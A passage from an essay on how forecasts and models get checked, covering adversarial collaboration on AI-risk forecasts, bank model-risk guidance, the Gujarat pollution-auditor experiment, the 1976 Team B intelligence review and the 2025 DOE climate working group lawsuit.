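Opponents could also share one forecasting model, each entering their own inputs, to see which inputs produce the disagreement. There seem to be very few cases of this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) list 17 published adversarial collaborations, most of them in psychology or experimental economics. None concerns a forecasting model, though they acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

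In climate economics, the closest case to an adversarial collaboration is probably William Nordhaus's response to the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report that called for urgent cuts in emissions. Nordhaus put the review's much lower discount rate into his own DICE model and found that this one input accounted for most of the difference between his advice and Stern's. He did this alone, as a critic, whereas FutureSearch entered its own numbers into the gaps method of the AI 2027 model at the invitation of the forecasters who had built it.

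FRI's formula is a very small shared model, and its published medians let us swap one group's inputs for the other's. One question was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070, a weaker form of the explosive growth that Davidson wrote about. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. The concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 26% if it happened and 19.75% if it didn't, while the sceptics put it at 0.5% and 0.1%. These inputs give an overall risk of 22.4% for the concerned group and 0.11% for the sceptics. Swapping only the growth forecasts lowers the concerned group's risk to 19.9% and raises the sceptics' to 0.27%.

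Even if the groups agreed completely about growth, a gap of about 20 points would therefore remain. They disagree mainly about how dangerous AI would be in either case. Results like this make sharing a model worthwhile, and this one takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But the formula doesn't explain where the 19.75% or the 0.1% comes from.

### Hidden assumptions and unmoved opinions

The main argument for adversarial collaboration is that an opponent knows where a position is weak and wants to test it there. The Linda experiments support this. Hertwig's proposal to drop the unrelated question exposed a condition that Kahneman's theory hadn't predicted, and Kahneman's reply exposed one that Hertwig's hadn't. A scholar surveyed by Isch and colleagues said working with opponents had shown that one of their own team's analytical decisions had partly caused a contradiction with an existing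 model. In FRI's study, a participant's suggestion led to the survey that found the two groups so close over a thousand years.

The main objection is that people rarely change their opinions. Even Kahneman's lecture on the method, *Adversarial Collaboration*, opens with his remark that "People don't change their minds." Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 collaborations. About 34% reported a change of view, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

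Those 29 were also unusual, because nobody who had started a collaboration and abandoned it replied. The researchers had contacted 87 people, and if none of the 58 who didn't answer had changed their minds, the share reporting a change would fall from 34% to 11%. Philip Tetlock co-wrote both this survey and FRI's study, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who favour the method.

FRI's participants were unusual too, but in a way that makes its result more convincing. FRI picked people who were willing to engage with opponents and paid them for their time, so they should have been among the easiest people to persuade. It also chose them from the two extremes, which exaggerated the size of the disagreement. By comparison, in the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, a gap of less than 3 points.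 The journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The original report's subtitle included the phrase "potential and pitfalls", while the article's included only "limits".

There may also be quicker ways to find out what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes software that extracts arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews. The paper reports much the same picture as FRI's months of work, with the disputes mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. But podcast guests don't usually say how likely they think an event is or how far it would shift their estimate of the risk. FRI needed those numbers to show that US economic growth before 2030 was irrelevant to both groups' estimates.

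The method did poorly at persuading participants but better at identifying why they disagreed. FRI's participants spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, estimated from the median hours for each group, and only one of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to a better understanding of the evidence. The project ruled out several popular explanations for the disagreement, showed that much of it is about timing, and found that even the best question would close about 5% of the gap between the groups.

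The collaboration was much weaker as a check on a forecast. The participants had reached their probabilities by judgement, so there was no model in which an opponent could find a faulty equation or a manipulated input. The Forecasting Research Institute has published its code and the anonymised forecasts in its *adversarial-collab* repository. Outsiders can use them to recalculate how far apart the two groups were, but can't reproduce the judgements behind the 20% and 0.12% forecasts.

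## Who picks and pays the checker: pollution auditors, Team B and a climate review

The Forecasting Research Institute picked its forecasters from both sides of the argument and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by reaching a particular conclusion. Anyone who commissions a check on a model must also decide whom to pick and how to pay them. American bank supervisors wrote a standard for this in 2011. Economists have since measured how much these choices matter, though they studied pollution auditors rather than modellers.

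### The bank supervisors' standard

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, to value what they own and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, on the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the full text.

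The main principle is "effective challenge", which the supervisors defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They thought this required incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers work separately from the people who built the model, and when their pay and appraisals depend on the quality of their criticism. Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The outside lawyer who noticed that West Coast officials had departed from their own guidance was competent to object and did so, but she had no influence over the decision.

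The supervisors allowed a model's builders to do some of the checking, as long as an independent person reviewed that work and did further tests. They didn't treat independence as valuable in itself, and suggested judging a bank's checks by what the checkers found and what managers did about it. They said a record of models changed after review is evidence that the checkers had influence. This test is useful because an outsider can ask to see the record.

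They also warned against leaving the checking to the people who use a model. A lending manager has a reason to complain when a model exaggerates losses, because the bank then lends less, but little reason when it understates them. Suppose a bank has ten such models, five with loss estimates 20% too high and five with estimates 20% too low, so the errors average out to zero. If the managers get only the high estimates corrected, the estimates will be 10% too low on average, even though each correction was right.

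On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the 2011 document as rescinded. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, but the conditions for it are now expertise, independence and influence, and the text does not mention pay. It also leaves open how often banks should review each model, which the 2011 guidance had set at once a year or more. In 2011 the supervisors also warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to error. Their definition of a model now excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so it would not cover a slip like Reinhart and Rogoff's.

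The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models makes a bank unsafe. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI for now, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The supervisors relied on experience and gave no measurements of how much a checker's incentives matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides measurements from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who takes measurements on three visits and reports them to the state's pollution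 regulator. Auditors can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify any who file false reports.

Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800 to carry out. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some samples. Factories could also shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

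The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half, chosen at random, on new terms for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later.
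- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories on the old terms, without warning the auditors. The table shows the share of boiler soot and dust readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

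| Terms | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, central fund, repeat measurements | 39% | 14% |

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. A reading just inside the limit is convenient to invent because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old terms reported readings within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new terms cut this gap to about 5 points.

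Audit firms reported more honestly when the factory no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their figures. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and her colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. Because the comparison was within the same firms, the difference can't be explained by the new terms attracting more honest auditors.

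The new terms also led factories to pollute less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which face the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty factories on the old terms. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost half, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

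The experiment tested the new terms together, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, though that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also doubted that some of the terms would work alone. For example, a factory that picks its own auditor can still choose a lenient one, even if someone else pays the fee.

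### What a model's sponsor can copy

A sponsor can easily copy the flat fee, but it should cover the cost of the work. A fee that is too low is a warning sign. If rebuilding a model would take three weeks and the fee pays for two days, the reviewer hasn't rebuilt it, however confident the review sounds. A sponsor can also let someone other than the author choose the reviewer, as The Unjournal does for research papers.

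Repeat checks work for slips, because a second reviewer can run the same code and any bug the first one missed counts against the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that goes further, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A model's sponsor could do this by planting 10 faults in a copy of the code, such as a wrong unit or a natural logarithm where the formula needs base 2. If the reviewer finds 7 of the 10, along with 14 genuine faults, the reviewer's detection rate is about 70%, so there were probably about 20 genuine faults and about 6 remain. The true number may be higher, because real faults are often subtler than planted ones.

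None of this works for judgements. An engineering college can measure the same factory chimney again ten days later, but nobody can measure the right doubling time for demand in the next decade. An accuracy bonus paid before the outcome is known would have to reward agreement with other reviewers, which would in effect pay people to guess the majority opinion. A sponsor could wait for the outcome before paying, which is practical for next year's demand but not for a forecast of 2100.

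Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use. A long-range forecast may have only a handful of competent reviewers, many of whom know the author. The regulator could fine or close a factory, while a reviewer can seldom penalize a forecaster. The researchers warned that their results might not apply in other settings.

### Team B

A sponsor who already distrusts a forecast may appoint reviewers who distrust it too. In the 1970s the American intelligence agencies wrote a yearly estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, thought the estimates were too low. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman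 proposed in August 1975 that outsiders compete with the agencies. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, headed off the proposal. The board tried again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

"Team B" was three panels of outsiders with access to the agencies' secret data. Two examined technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory board helped choose all three panels. The panels worked separately from the agencies' analysts, then met with them three times to argue over the drafts.

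Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union intended to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was already doing so. It argued that the agencies had misread Soviet plans by judging them against the American idea that nobody can win a nuclear war, because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The panel believed Soviet leaders were building forces to fight such a war, survive it and win. Its top-secret report that December had the subtitle "an alternative view" and was later released as the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976).

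The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review legitimate but found that the third panel's membership was "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although its job was to write alternatives to the 1976 estimate. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous experts. Someone leaked a garbled, one-sided account to the press. The committee rejected a newspaper's claim that Team B had reversed the official estimate.

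The two technical panels did much better, with give-and-take on both sides and useful corrections. The same people had helped choose them, so the choice of reviewers can't fully explain the difference. Experts can test a claim about a missile against intelligence data, much as the colleges in Gujarat could test a claim about a chimney, and this leaves less room for their prior opinions. Evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted was more ambiguous, so the prior opinions of the panel judging it had more influence on the answer.

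Paul Warnke, an arms control official at the time, later wrote that the third panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". The Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, a critical account, quotes him and Anne Cahn, who studied the episode and reported that the panel's main conclusions were already public. This suggests that the advisory board could have roughly predicted the panel's conclusions before the panel saw any secret data, though it doesn't show that the panel was wrong.

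The senators disagreed about whether the selection was a fault. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates gloomier. He pointed out that the Defense Department and the armed services already helped write the estimates and could record a dissent. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official view, because the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had misled their readers. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

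Malcolm Wallop made the best objection to the committee's report. The committee had declined to judge which side's estimates were correct, and he didn't see how anyone could assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was true. He said the agencies had first predicted that the Soviet Union wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, then that it wouldn't go far beyond that number, and then that it wouldn't seek decisive superiority, and that each prediction had turned out wrong.

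Team B's forecasts also went wrong, in the other direction. Cahn reported in 1993 that the panel had expected roughly twice as many Backfire bombers by 1984 as the Soviet Union turned out to have. Its larger claim, about Soviet intentions, is harder to score, because a country can build many missiles either because it plans to win a war or because it is afraid of losing one. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, rejected the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims as "far too simplistic". But it found the panel "close to the mark" in complaining that the agencies did too little to understand Soviet thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted extracts from the panel's work with an introduction arguing that some of the faults the panel identified persist in American intelligence.

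Critics chosen because a forecast seems too low will find reasons it is too low, much as the lending managers find only the errors that lose them business. The critics may be right about most of those reasons, and their own forecast may still be too high.

### The 2025 climate review

In March 2025 the US Department of Energy set up a Climate Working Group to write a critical review of climate science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked its five members. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, describes them as known for their scepticism about climate science. The group sent its report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May. The EPA cited it in proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for American limits on emissions. The public first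 saw the report on 29 July, according to S&P Global.

The five argued that climate models tend to simulate more warming than instruments have recorded in recent decades, and that researchers rely too much on scenarios in which emissions grow implausibly fast. The first claim can partly be checked against measurements, though the result depends on which models, years and instruments someone compares. The second requires judgement, since nobody knows how much fuel people will burn in 2080. Climate scientists were already familiar with both subjects, and a fair panel could have examined them.

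Dozens of independent scientists wrote a joint rebuttal saying that the report was full of errors and misrepresented climate science (NPR, 2025). The department's stated aim was to "provide clarity and balance", and the five said they had focused on topics that earlier assessments had played down or left out. This is close to Moynihan's defence of Team B. If the official assessments already represent one view, a second panel with the same members would add little.

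But Team B had to face the analysts it was criticising before its report was final. The EPA, by contrast, had the working group's report for about two months before outside climate scientists could answer it. The group revised a draft after federal employees commented on it, but the government kept the reviewers' names secret until a judge ordered it to release them. Until then, readers couldn't tell who had reviewed the draft or whether any reviewer disagreed with the five.

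The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued on 12 August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside groups that advise the government to meet in public, keep open records and represent a fair balance of views. They alleged that Wright had chosen every member for scepticism, and that none of them agreed with the large majority of climate scientists. Wright disbanded the group by letter on 3 September. The department argued that the law didn't apply, because the group had met only to exchange facts or information with an official.

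Judge William Young rejected that argument on 17 September, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He ruled that the report amounted to advice on climate policy, not just a literature review. He refused to order the immediate release of the group's records because the plaintiffs had not shown that waiting would cause them irreparable harm. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that the department had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints.

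At a hearing in December, a government lawyer said the government was "not contesting the merits" of the case against the department under the act, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young ordered the department to hand over the records. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the group had not been exempt from the act, found that the disclosures had remedied the harm, and dismissed the claims against the EPA for lack of persuasive evidence. As of October 2026, the Climate Litigation Database listed no later ruling, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still marked the case as ongoing.

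The court ruled on how the department had set up the group, not on whether its criticisms of climate models were correct. A one-sided panel can still make valid criticisms, so these have to be judged on scientific grounds.

The lawsuit did produce the reviewers' own correspondence, which outsiders almost never get. The two environmental groups published the records in January. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) claims that they contain countless examples of ideological bias. That is a political opponent's reading and deserves the same caution as the group's own report. But unlike a finished report, emails written during drafting can show whether someone settled on a conclusion first and then looked for support. Laidlaw had to judge the West Coast officials' motives without a full search of their emails.

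### Friends, opponents and a random draw

A friendly reviewer usually shares the author's assumptions, so has little reason to question them. Open Philanthropy's choice of growth economists to review Davidson's report is a mild example, since nobody asked them about his AI forecast. An opponent will question the assumptions but may replace them with ones just as convenient for the other side. Team B and the climate working group both had this weakness, and the people who appointed them had a stake in the result.

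Random selection, which worked in Gujarat, doesn't solve the problem when experts disagree about a judgement. If 90% of the qualified reviewers in a field accept an assumption and 10% reject it, about 59% of randomly drawn five-person panels (0.9⁵) would contain nobody inclined to challenge it. Someone who wants the assumption challenged has to find a dissenter, which was Moynihan's point.

By the same arithmetic, five randomly chosen reviewers would all reject the assumption only once in 100,000 draws. If a sponsor's five experts all reject it, their agreement is evidence of how the sponsor chose them and almost no evidence of opinion in the field. Their arguments may still be good, but readers should judge each one separately instead of counting how many experts agree.

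The Senate committee recommended that outside experts continue to review the intelligence estimates, in panels that were "broadly representative". The Federal Advisory Committee Act has a similar requirement, but balance is hard to define. A panel that matched the field in the example would have four or five members who accept the assumption and at most one who doesn't, while an even split would make the minority view look as common as the majority one. Wright could say that his five balanced all the scientists who had written the earlier assessments. Choosing independent judges for a prize contest raises the same problem, because they bring their own opinions to the essays.

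Wallop preferred separate teams, each making the strongest case it could from the same evidence. That avoids the argument over what counts as balance, but the reader then needs some way to choose between the teams. Moynihan suggested looking at how well each line of argument had predicted recent events. By that standard Team B looked good in 1978, when officials in Washington were coming to share its view of the Soviet build-up, and worse in 1984, when the bombers it expected hadn't appeared. A government deciding in 1978 how many missiles to buy could not have waited for the later evidence.

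The bank supervisors' third condition, influence, is also a problem here. They worried that competent critics would be ignored. A critic appointed by a minister who wants a particular answer can have too much influence, because the minister may act on the criticism before anyone has tested it. The EPA cited the working group's report in a proposed rule within about two months of receiving it, whereas GiveWell took a year to consider Noah Haber's advice on ranking charities.
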